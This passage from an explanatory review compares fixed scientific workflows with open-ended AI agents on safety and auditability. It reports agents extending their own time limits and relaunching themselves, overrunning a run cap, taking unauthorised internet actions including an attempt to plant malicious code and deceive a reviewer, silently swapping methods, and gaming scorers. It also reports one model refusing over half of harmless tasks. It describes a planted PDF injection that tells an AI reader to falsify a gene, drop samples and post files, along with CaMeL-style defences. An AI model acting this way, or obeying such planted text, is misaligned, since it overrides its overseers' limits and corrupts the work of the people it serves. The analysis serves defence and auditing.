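### The pattern and the missing comparisons

The table applies the fairness test to each study.

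| Study | What it compared | Held equal | Not equal or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoluminescence | A typed tool and three commercial models | Data and request | Model and written method |
| BioAgent Bench | Agents with different models and harnesses | Tasks and data | No fixed workflow took part; the grader favoured completion |
| BioWorkflow Bench | Agents with different written lessons | Model family, tools and evaluator | No expert workflow took part; most overall scores are estimates |
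| AI Scientist | Two versions, described side by side | Very little | Models, search and review all differed |
| Simple Baselines | Simple and elaborate loops | Prompt, budget and evaluator | Mix of models; one run per problem for ShinkaEvolve |
| The Little Scientist | More and less prescribed process | Model, evaluator and number of rounds | Tokens; one task |

None of these studies compares a fixed workflow with an open-ended agent while holding all five conditions equal, so the evidence supports a weaker conclusion, which depends on the kind of work. For a settled analysis, a tested workflow is the safer choice if one exists, because agents come close to it on short tasks but fall far behind on long ones. If no workflow exists, an agent can often produce a usable short one, though someone should check it before relying on it. For open research, the strongest results come from systems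 that let the model propose almost anything but give it no control over the scoring. Prescribing how the model should reason did not help in the one study that tested it.

The most useful missing experiment would take few resources. Researchers could run each BioWorkflow Bench task in four versions with the same model: the expert workflow with the model filling in its inputs, an agent that can look up published workflows, an agent given a written method, and an agent given only the request. They could repeat the test with the corrupted and decoy files from BioAgent Bench, since an agent might do better than a workflow that doesn't check for bad data. Each version would need several runs, and the graders shouldn't know which version produced which output.

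For open research, anyone with the public code could run both versions of the AI Scientist on the same topics with the same models and send all the papers, including the failures, to reviewers. Someone could also give an open-ended agent AlphaEvolve's evaluator and budget and let it decide when to sample, refine or redefine the problem. Gideoni and colleagues found that redefining the problem brought the largest gain, and in their study only people could do it.

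## What can go wrong when a model may choose any tool?

A system that can redefine its own problem may find better results, but it can also do things that nobody wanted. The basic safety argument for fixed workflows is that the engine runs only the tasks in the graph, so people can identify the worst case before the run starts.

### What the graph rules out

Let V be the set of tasks in a workflow. For each task v, let A(v) be everything the task can do outside its own calculation, such as writing files, contacting web addresses or moving an instrument. The workflow as a whole can do

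E = ⋃ A(v), taken over every v in V

The geneticist's workflow downloads files from one catalogue, counts variants and writes a table to one folder. She can read E line by line. The workflow might fill her disk, waste computing time or give her a wrong table, but it can't send an email or publish her data. As long as the slots hold only things like population codes, nothing the model puts in them adds to E.

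The argument puts a limit on how much harm a run can do, but not on how often runs go wrong. It holds even for a workflow that produces a wrong table every time. The worst case can also be very bad if the graph includes a step that heats a flask or deletes old files.

Nobody can list E for an open-ended agent in the same way. If the agent has only typed tools, the geneticist can list what each call could do on its own, but harm can come from a combination of calls. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a file assistant with two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Neither looks dangerous, but together they can find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. An agent with 20 tools that makes 38 calls, the average in the HEPTAPOD physics runs, could call them in about 10⁴⁹ different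 sequences. If the agent can also write code, the only firm limit is the isolated environment where the code runs.

### Acting outside the task

An agent works toward a goal, and a limit on its run is an obstacle to that goal. If the limit is set in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can change the limit as a step toward the goal.

The best-known scientific case comes from the first version of Sakana AI's system. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that when experiments ran past the developers' time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of trying to make the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched the system itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person stepped in. In another, it saved a checkpoint after every training update and used nearly a terabyte of storage.

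None of this requires bad intent. Programmers raise time limits all the time, and the model had probably seen many examples. The developers acknowledged that the system had minimal sandboxing, so the model could change the limit. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), which describes agents that run studies with human participants, uses a safer arrangement. The coding agent may adjust its own time limit, but only up to a ceiling it can't change, and separate hard limits apply to storage. With those restrictions, the AI Scientist's edit would have given it some extra minutes at most.

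A limit stated only in the prompt is even weaker. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (2026) describes an agent whose prompt allowed up to 20 runs. The agent titled its twentieth plan "Final Comprehensive Approach" and then kept experimenting. A run limit enforced by the harness would have stopped it.

### Cyber tests in 2026

In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, the institute ran seven models on a security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

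| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent events. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the reviewer. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. OpenAI has also reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber evaluation earlier the same month.

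AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The public can't use the models in that configuration. Some prompts were also faulty and implied that no solution existed within the rules, but in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people and had not thought it necessary.

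The results therefore don't show how often scientific agents would behave this way. Analysing genetic data doesn't involve looking for ways into computer systems, as a security challenge does, and a scientist's agent would normally have its filters on. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how much the agents were treating the exercise as fiction.

Two of the conditions are common in research, though. Scientific agents often have internet access, and research tasks often turn out to be impossible as stated. A geneticist might ask for a dataset that its owners have not released, and an agent that keeps trying to get it may try methods she would never have approved. The agents at AISI used access that the institute had given them for downloading tools, and did not break out of their test environment. AISI had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models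 and says it was too slow to reconsider.

A workflow that can only download from one catalogue could not have taken any of the 19 actions or attempted the security challenge.

### Changing the method after a failure

An agent that can't complete a step as instructed may substitute a different one, because any call that runs will clear the error. The geneticist's agent could swap GRCh37 for GRCh38 in this way, and the agent in BioAgent Bench sometimes switched to a different approach when its input files were corrupt. A substitution can be the right response, but the person who asked for the analysis may never learn about it.

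An agent may also make such a change for reasons other than getting around an error. In the study with the 20-run cap, the agent tried to improve the algorithms in eleven published papers and reported beating each paper's baseline. In one experiment, it compared its program with an older, classical method instead of the method the paper proposed, because the classical method did much better on the chosen dataset. That was the harder comparison and probably a reasonable choice, but "beat the baseline" means something different in that experiment, and someone who read only the totals would not know.

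Sometimes the agent fails to carry out its plan. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test, found that the system could not get five of its twelve ideas to run. One experiment that did run was meant to compare four settings of a parameter, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The code kept the parameter at 2 throughout, so the results could not show how the settings compared.

If the GRCh37 file is missing and a fixed workflow has no branch for that case, the engine stops. The geneticist loses time but learns exactly what went wrong.

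### Satisfying the scorer

Many scientific agents try to raise a number, such as a prediction score or a p-value's distance from a threshold. The number is only a stand-in for what the scientist wants. For any candidate result x, write

s(x) = q(x) + e(x)

where s is the score, q is the real quality and e is the error in the scorer. As the tests by Gideoni and colleagues suggest, a search for the highest s tends to favour candidates with a large e. If the agent can also edit the scorer, it can make e as large as it likes.

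*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems doing unexpected things, most of them new and told by the researchers involved. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to fake success. Many of the cases involve reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding high scores. Keeping the best of many attempts can have a similar effect even when the model doesn't learn during the run.

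Clear cases of scientific agents tampering with a scorer are rare. The closest scientific example is a run in Smith's search for DNA motifs, where the model satisfied the scorer instead of finding motifs. The scorer was fixed code that the model could not change. Keeping a scorer out of the model's reach therefore prevents tampering, but it doesn't stop the search from exploiting the scorer's errors.

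For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read two research agents' raw model calls and all their committed code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In a survey for the same study, 7 of 11 respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or run analyses until one looked significant. Two case studies can't show how often agents behave this well, and an agent writing a paper has less to exploit than one that gets a score after every attempt.

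### Following instructions planted in data

Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or file that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. It works because the user's request and the documents share one context. Training teaches a model to give the request priority, but nothing in the structure of the context enforces this. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for automated laboratories, cites national-security guidance that warns against mixing tool descriptions, control flow and data in this way.

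Research agents are particularly exposed to planted instructions because their work involves reading other people's documents. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) lists what such an instruction could do. One in a retrieved paper could slant a literature summary. One in the file that describes a dataset could lead the agent to drop inconvenient rows, and one in a software package could lead a coding agent to add a hidden weakness to the program it is writing.

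People have already planted hidden instructions in scientific papers. According to the literature review in *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on machine-written peer review, researchers began studying the problem after reports that authors were putting invisible instructions in their PDFs to influence AI reviewers. One of the resulting studies hid text in 26 rejected conference papers and tested them on four commercial models. These instructions target reviewers, but an agent that searches the literature can open the same PDFs.

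Some newer models are much better at ignoring planted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with 949 attack attempts in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1% of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.6%, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. Fable 5's rate may be low partly because it refuses often, since it also declined 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same environment. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero doesn't mean it is immune, because a large public competition with attackers who adapted to their targets found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested.

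### One planted sentence, two designs

Suppose the geneticist gives the system a paper and asks it to find the gene the paper links to a disease, then compare variation in that gene between European and African populations. The PDF contains a line of white text with instructions for any AI reader to report a different gene, leave out the African samples and post the project's files to a web address.

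In the fixed workflow, one task fetches the paper and another asks a model to fill in a single field, the gene's name. The populations come from her request, and prewritten code looks up the coordinates, extracts the data and writes the table. In the agent, the paper's text, including the planted line, stays in the context while the model chooses every later call.

| Planted instruction | Fixed workflow | Open-ended agent |
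|---|---|---|
| Report a different gene | Can succeed, because any known gene fits the slot | Can succeed |
| Leave out the African samples | Cannot succeed, because no slot that reads the paper controls the populations | Can succeed when the agent selects samples or writes the analysis |
| Post the project's files | Cannot succeed, because no task posts anything | Can succeed if the agent has a suitable web tool or can run code with internet access |

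The agent may well ignore all three instructions, and a strong model usually would. But the geneticist has to trust the model in the right-hand column, while in the middle column she has to trust it only for the gene, which she can check because the table names it and she can read the paper.

The workflow's protection depends on the slot being narrow. If the workflow also asked the model to summarise the paper in a paragraph, the planted line could put false claims into her report. If a second model later read that paragraph, the planted instruction could reach the second model too.

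### Fixing the plan before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The strictest of their six patterns is close to a fixed workflow, in which the model turns a request into one or more predefined actions and never sees the results.

In a looser pattern, called plan-then-execute, the model uses the user's request to list its tool calls before it reads anything else. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss would commit to one call that reads the calendar and another that emails a named address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry could change the text of the email but could not add a third call. Another pattern suits a scientist screening hundreds of papers. A separate model reads each paper and may return only yes or no,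 and code combines the answers, so a malicious paper can corrupt only its own entry.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2025, combines a plan with a separate reader. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the parts:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
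3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools, and the planner never sees its output.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against security policies, which are also ordinary code.

For the geneticist, the planner's program might look like this:

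```
paper = fetch(link)
gene = quarantined_model("Which gene is linked to the disease?", paper)
data = extract(gene, ["EUR", "AFR"])
save_table(compare(data))
```

The planted line can still change the value of `gene`, but it can't change the populations or add code that posts files. In the formalism of Shin and colleagues, the model writes the transition rule δ for this one request, and the rule stays fixed while the program reads the paper.

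Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent hands subtasks to several other agents. They did not turn on any data policies, so the results show what fixing the plan achieves by itself.

| Model | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL in every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
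| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Flash Lite's low rate of successful attacks without CaMeL probably reflects limited ability, because it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks and may have failed to carry out the attackers' instructions too.

All the attacks that still worked under CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. The coordinating agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack succeeded. The lesson applies to any scientific system in which one model instructs another.

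Even when the plan holds, untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, if the geneticist's program skips a population when the paper describes its data as unreliable, a sentence planted in the paper can make the program skip that population.

### What a fixed plan costs

CaMeL also lowered the agents' success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 tasks about industrial equipment, such as finding which sensors relate to an overheating compressor. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so CaMeL seems to hurt better planners less.

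Most of the failures happened because the planner committed to a program before seeing any data. In some tasks, only a tool's result showed that another step was needed. An ordinary agent could add the step, but a CaMeL agent could follow only the paths already in its program. The planner also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the code that reads that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

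Fixed plans also produced silent errors. When one agent could not find data for the requested machine or period, it sometimes returned data for a similar one, and the coordinating program carried on. In one published example, a model wrote a program to list the sensors at a site called MAIN and included a fallback that would use the first site in the database if MAIN was missing. That run did not need the fallback, but an attentive reader could have found it in the plan and removed it.

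How much these restrictions limit an agent depends on its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little, because the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions it takes. An agent that queries a database loses more if its model can't see the results, because the model can't judge whether the data are sufficient to answer the question. A coding agent that sees only strictly formatted descriptions of outside software can't learn from the software's documentation or examples, which is how Coscientist learned to use the heater–shaker.

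Literature research is hard to plan in advance because what one paper says often determines which paper to read next. A plan can include "search for every gene this paper mentions" but not an idea the agent gets only after reading it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of what it does. By that rule, an agent could search the literature freely, since a bad search wastes little, but would need an approved plan before sending data anywhere or moving a robot.

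### Where fixed workflows still fail

A fixed workflow restricts the model but not the person using it. A well-tested synthesis workflow will make a dangerous compound as reliably as a harmless one unless someone has added a check. ChemCrow checked requests against a list of known controlled chemicals, but such a check misses anything that is not on the list. The risk is greater in cloud laboratories, where customers send experiments as code and robots carry them out. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that someone can design an experiment in one country and have it run in another, and that screening remains largely voluntary. An open-ended agent has some advantage here because its model may refuse a harmful request, but Fable 5 also refused harmless ones, which shows that this filter is unreliable.

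Each step must also do only what its author believes it does. A cleanup task that points to the wrong folder will delete results on every run, and checking the list of possible actions won't reveal the error if the task is described there as "removes temporary files". *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns that code written by a model can pass its tests and still solve the problem in a scientifically inappropriate way. If people put such code in a graph, the engine will run it as written.

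A schema doesn't stop a bad value that falls within the allowed range. Suppose a model can set a heating step to any temperature from 20 to 150 °C. A setting of 80 °C is sensible for water but dangerous for diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C and catches fire easily. The step needs a rule that depends on the solvent, and someone has to think of it before the run.

The safety argument fails almost completely when a slot accepts code, because A(v) for a task such as "run script" is whatever a script can reach. The first AI Scientist followed a largely fixed sequence, but the model could still edit the time limit because it could rewrite the experiment file. A barrier around the script, such as a container with no access to the timer, would have prevented the edit, and an open-ended agent can have the same barrier.

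Finally, people may stop checking the model's work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions, and *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* describes the temptation to leave a model working unattended for a long time. People may also stop checking a workflow that has run correctly 200 times, and its later results may go into a paper without review.

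Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give the example of an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of newly synthesised compounds. Later analysis showed that many were ordered versions of disordered materials that chemists already knew, and that one had leaked into the results from the system's training data. The published correction withdrew the main claims of novelty. The robots had worked properly, but the software had identified the compounds from their X-ray patterns using fits that a human expert would have rejected. The errors reached publication because nobody had independently checked the identifications.

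## What can an auditor check in each design?

An auditor judges a result without having produced it, as a journal reviewer, a drug inspector or a colleague who inherits the project does. The autonomous laboratory's compounds reached publication before anyone had audited them. With a fixed workflow, an auditor can review the procedure before a run to decide whether it suits every request the workflow will accept, and can reconstruct what happened from the records afterwards. An open-ended agent has no procedure to review until it has finished, so most of the auditing has to happen after the run, usually from poorer records.

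### Counting the possible runs

One version of the geneticist's form has two slots. The first accepts one of 31 population codes (26 populations and five continental groups), and the second accepts one of 32 chromosomes and named regions, so there are 31 × 32 = 992 possible requests. If each takes a minute, one computer can run them all in about 17 hours, and the geneticist can compare the answers with those from a program she trusts. Allowing comparisons between two groups raises the count to 465 pairs × 32 = 14,880. But each comparison only combines two results she has already tested, so she needs just a few more tests to check the comparing step.

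The count stays small because both slots are menus. If the form accepted any start and end position, chromosome 6 alone, with about 171 million letters, would allow roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁶ regions, too many to test. Software testers in this situation try some ordinary cases and some awkward ones, such as an empty region or the last letter of the chromosome. This works because the same code handles every region, so a correct answer for one region is good evidence that the answers for nearby regions are correct too.

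An agent with 20 tools and 10 steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible tool sequences, not counting the arguments passed to each tool. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 300,000 years. The agent would never choose most of them. In Sochat and Milroy's variant-calling test, 20 workflows used only 7 sequences of scientific operations. But an auditor can't list in advance which sequences the agent will choose. A good run is also weaker evidence about the next one than it would be with a fixed workflow, because a small change in the prompt's wording or the data can lead the model to a different method.

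The auditor therefore has to test a sample of runs or check every run. If an agent fails on a share p of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n test runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

An auditor needs 299 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be confident that it is below 0.1%. Agent tests in the scientific literature are usually much smaller. HEPTAPOD succeeded in seven of ten runs on the leptoquark task, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. Such estimates apply only to requests like those in the sample and to the model version tested. If a failure would be too serious, someone has to check each run, which for HEPTAPOD would mean reading 38 calls on average, whereas reviewers of a fixed workflow read the steps once.

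An auditor also needs to do some sampling for a fixed workflow with a model in it, because a scientist can phrase a request in any number of ways. Balis and colleagues tested 150 queries, and 125 of the resulting forms were correct, so the true rate for similar queries could be anywhere from about 76% to 89%. But this is only one step, and the geneticist can check it on each run by comparing her request with a short form.

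### What the records contain

A workflow engine has the whole plan before it starts, so it can record each task against that plan. Nextflow, for example, stores each task's exact command, output and exit code in a folder labelled with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the script or the inputs change. *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, a draft US Department of Energy guide by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, recommends making every dataset traceable to its source, the code that transformed it, the parameters and the results of any checks. The guide's editors used generative AI to draft much of it and are still reviewing the text, so it is better evidence of the laboratories' aims than of their practice.

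An agent's transcript lists, in order, the request, each tool call with its arguments, each result, and whatever the model wrote in between. If a tool call ran a script, the transcript includes the script but may not include the versions of the packages it loaded or a list of the files it changed.

| Auditor's question | Workflow engine's record | Agent's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Which steps ran? | Every task, against the planned graph | Every call that went through the harness |
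| Is a step missing? | The graph shows what should have run | The auditor has to know what should have run |
| What did a step use? | The inputs declared for that task | The arguments, though anything in the context may have influenced the call |
| Which software versions? | Recorded if the authors named a container or environment | Recorded only if the harness or the agent noted them |
| Why this method? | The authors can explain it | The model's own explanation |

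An engine's log can also be incomplete. If a script inside a task downloads an undeclared file, the download will not appear in the log.

### Replaying and rerunning

Suppose an auditor doubts a result from the geneticist's agent and wants to reproduce it. "Reproduce" could mean any of these operations:

| Operation | What runs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the stored outputs | Nothing, because software reads the results back from the log | The log is complete enough to rebuild the result |
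| Repeat the logged calls | The programs, with the logged arguments | The programs still give the same numbers |
| Rerun the request | The model and the programs | The agent reached the same answer again |

Replay always matches if the log is intact, because it returns what the log already contains. It lets the auditor inspect every intermediate table without recomputing it. But if the agent drew equal numbers of people from each population on this run, a replay will include that step every time, so it can't show whether the agent would take the step again next month. Repeating the logged calls and rerunning the request are nearly the same operation in a fixed workflow, where only the slot values can change, but they can give quite different results for an agent, as GPT-5.5's reruns did in the photoluminescence study.

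### Asking the model why

The transcript often includes the model's reasons for each step, but these reasons can leave out something that influenced its decision. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its explanation 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

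Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the underlying problem remains. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an article for pharmaceutical manufacturers, points out that a model asked to explain its reasoning produces more output, which doesn't necessarily show how it computed its answer. Drapeau thinks a plausible story can be worse than no explanation if it gives an inspector unjustified confidence.

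An auditor can use the written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the model wrote that it had excluded duplicate samples, the log should contain a call that did so, and the row count should have dropped. The harness writes the log, so the log doesn't depend on the model's account being true or complete.

### R-LAM

Two systems from 2026 try to give agents records as good as a workflow engine's. Sureshkumar (2026), in *R-LAM*, released in January, lets the model choose the steps but not run anything itself. The name comes from "large action models", a term for language models that act through tools. The model proposes each action as a structured object:

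a = ⟨id, type, inputs, parameters, preconditions, effects, metadata⟩

The preconditions are what must be true before the action runs, for example that a file exists, and the effects are what should change. Separate software checks the proposed action, runs it in an isolated environment and adds it to a graph, along with its outputs, the time and a fingerprint of the software environment. Arrows show which later actions depended on it, so the run produces a DAG even though nobody drew one in advance. Failed actions stay in the graph, and each repair is linked to the failure it followed. If the geneticist's agent replaced a missing GRCh37 file with the GRCh38 version, the auditor would see the failed download linked to the substitution.

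An auditor can also fork the graph to test whether a doubtful choice affected the answer. This means keeping the stored results up to a chosen step, changing one parameter, and running only the steps that follow, which saves computation.

Sureshkumar tested R-LAM on a five-step task: load a public breast cancer dataset, calculate statistics, standardise the measurements, train a simple classifier and evaluate it. A plain script, an unconstrained agent and an agent under R-LAM all reached an accuracy of 0.9877. R-LAM logged all five actions, while the unconstrained agent's pipeline logged none. R-LAM could also replay the result without training the classifier again. When Sureshkumar deliberately made the training step fail, R-LAM recorded the error and linked the recovery to it.

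These results show that the software works as designed on a very easy case. The five steps have one sensible order, so the agent had no real choices to record. The unconstrained agent had no logging, although many agent harnesses keep at least a transcript, and the script ran without a workflow engine, which would have recorded the run. The results table is also hard to interpret because it gives the unconstrained agent full marks for preserving failed actions, while the text describes it as ending without structured failure records. The table marks that agent's output as varying between runs, but Sureshkumar does not explain what varied.

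Sureshkumar treats any action missing from the log as if it had not happened. That is a sensible rule for deciding which results to accept, but an unlogged script can still delete files outside the isolated environment. R-LAM also assumes that outside programs give the same output for the same recorded inputs, which is false for a web service that updates its data.

### Execution lineage

In May 2026, Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, proposed a stricter system, which they call execution lineage. The model writes the content of each step but cannot add steps or read anything that the step has not declared as an input. This makes it a fixed workflow whose slots hold whole documents. Each step v has an identity:

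k_v = h(σ_v, x_v, {k_u : u ∈ pred(v)})

Here σ_v is the specification of the step, x_v is a fingerprint of its inputs, and the k_u are the identities of the steps that feed into it. The function h combines these into one value, the step's identity. If the identity hasn't changed, the software reuses the stored result. If it has changed, the identity of every later step that depends on it changes too, and the software reruns the step and all of those later steps.

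If the geneticist changes only how the final table rounds percentages, the downloading and counting steps keep their identities and only the table step runs again. If she replaces the data file for chromosome 6, only the steps that depend on it run again. An auditor can then tell which results belong to the current data and which are out of date. Workflow engines already do much of this for ordinary programs. Avoiding unnecessary reruns is more valuable when a model writes the output, because running the step again would probably produce different text.

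Rosen and Rosen tested the idea on a policy memo about expanding telehealth, with GPT-5.2 and three runs per condition. In one task, they changed a document about recruiting staff, which was irrelevant to the memo. In the other, they added a budget rule that the memo had to follow. They compared execution lineage with two agent-style updates, in which the model received the old memo and the current sources and rewrote the memo. In one of these updates, the model also received a description of the change.

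| | Rewrite | Rewrite, told what changed | Execution lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change: memo left untouched | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Irrelevant change: recruiting material entered the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Irrelevant change: input tokens | 11,655 | 11,694 | 382 |
| Budget rule: memo follows it | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Budget rule: consistency with the supporting documents (1 is perfect) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
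| Budget rule: time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The budget rule is the more interesting task for an auditor. All the final memos were correct, so someone who read only the memo would have passed every system. But the rewritten memos no longer fully matched the supporting documents, and the next person to work from those documents could inherit the mismatch. Rosen and Rosen did not test whether such mismatches build up over many revisions.

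The comparison was uneven by design, because execution lineage received a graph showing which documents the memo depended on and the rewriting systems did not. Software with this graph will leave the memo alone almost by definition. More surprisingly, the model still imported the recruiting material when told exactly what had changed. Rosen and Rosen credit only their own system with leaving the earlier documents untouched, but they report no results on that measure for the other two. Both work at ThruWire, and they accept that an agent harness with better tracking of its own state could narrow the gap.

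The identity covers only declared inputs, and someone has to declare them correctly. If a step depends on an undeclared file, that file can change without changing the identity, and the software will reuse a stale result.

### What regulated laboratories must show

Legal audit requirements of this kind apply to medicine makers and the laboratories that work for them, but not to most academic research, including the geneticist's. The three most important official texts differ in legal force.

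| Text | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US) | Electronic records and signatures that drug rules require | Binding since 1997 |
| Guidance on AI credibility (US) | AI results that support regulatory decisions about drugs | Non-binding draft of January 2025, which Drapeau still called a draft in August 2026 |
| Annex 22 (EU and partner countries) | AI models in medicine manufacturing | Consultation draft of July 2025, still not final in early November 2026 |

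The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Part 11 requires laboratories to validate their systems and keep secure, time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted a record, without hiding the earlier version. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of these provisions, but the underlying rules that require the records still apply. Part 11 also calls, where appropriate, for checks that enforce the permitted order of steps. A workflow engine enforces that order automatically, but an agent that chooses its own order can meet this requirement only if its harness blocks out-of-order calls.

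Under the draft guidance on AI credibility, the user assesses a model for a particular use, not for general validity. The user defines a question and a context of use, which is the specific role the model will play in answering it. The user then judges the risk from how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The remaining steps are to plan the tests, run them, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate for that use. The guidance accepts evidence from sampling, so it does not rule out agents. But "analyse this dataset" is a poor context of use, because the auditor can't tell what a representative sample of requests would look like.

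The FDA has also applied existing manufacturing rules to AI. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) describes an April 2026 warning letter to a company that had used AI to write drug specifications and production records. The FDA told the company that an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The article raises the question of how much review is enough, which is even harder to answer for an agent. The letter leaves unclear whether a reviewer who approves the final report has also cleared the 38 calls that produced it.

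The strictest text is the draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, a cooperation scheme of medicine inspectorates from many countries, which consulted on it together with the European Commission. The draft covers only static models, which don't learn during use, that "when given identical inputs, provide identical outputs". It excludes generative AI and large language models by name, and states that they "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Critical applications in good manufacturing practice (GMP) are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In non-critical work, manufacturers may use language models if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

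The draft requires detailed records for the models it does allow. The manufacturer must approve a test plan and acceptance criteria before testing, and record which data it used, when and how many times. For critical uses, it must also record which features of the data contributed to each decision, and evaluate whether any later change to the model or the process requires a new test. Drapeau argues that several of these controls don't fit language models from outside suppliers. A manufacturer can't prove that its test cases were absent from the model's training data, and it can't put a model under change control if the supplier can alter it without notice.

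The draft does not use the word "agent", so inspectors would have to classify an agent by its properties. The exclusion covers agents that run on a language model, as well as critical fixed workflows in which a language model does a single step. The draft excludes such models because they may not give identical outputs for the same input, but deterministic servers like those Thinking Machines Lab built can make them do so. Even then, an auditor could not predict the output for a slightly different input.

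The exclusion may be dropped. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's page for a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, and the agency is still considering its position. It asked experts whether guardrails deal adequately with auditability and traceability, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. According to the most recent update, a consultant's column of 4 November 2026 in Pharmaceutical Online titled *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the draft had drawn about 1,300 comments, and the agency had said in February that it expected a final document by the end of the year.

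### A complete record of the wrong analysis

A sceptic could object that a complete audit trail doesn't show whether the analysis was suitable. The flawed first version of the photoluminescence tool would still have logged every input, version and parameter correctly.

In the Pharmaceutical Online column, Sachin Bhandari describes advising a company whose AI tool classified manufacturing deviations, which are departures from approved procedure, by risk. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. It relied on words such as "sterile" and gave a low or medium score when they were absent, even to some deviations that should have been rated high.

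The objection is right that records can't establish whether a method suits a problem. Someone who knows the subject has to judge that, preferably before the run. PIC/S would require an expert to describe the data a model is meant to handle, and the manufacturer to monitor whether new data still fit that description. Either step might have flagged the packaging site. Bhandari's client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

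But the records also helped the team find the error, because every record had the same fields and the reviewers could compare several months of classifications side by side. A fixed workflow produces comparable records automatically, but when an agent arranges its steps differently each time, an auditor with 200 transcripts first has to work out which runs used the same method. Structured actions like R-LAM's would make this easier, because the auditor could search for every run in which, say, an extra filter followed the variant calling.

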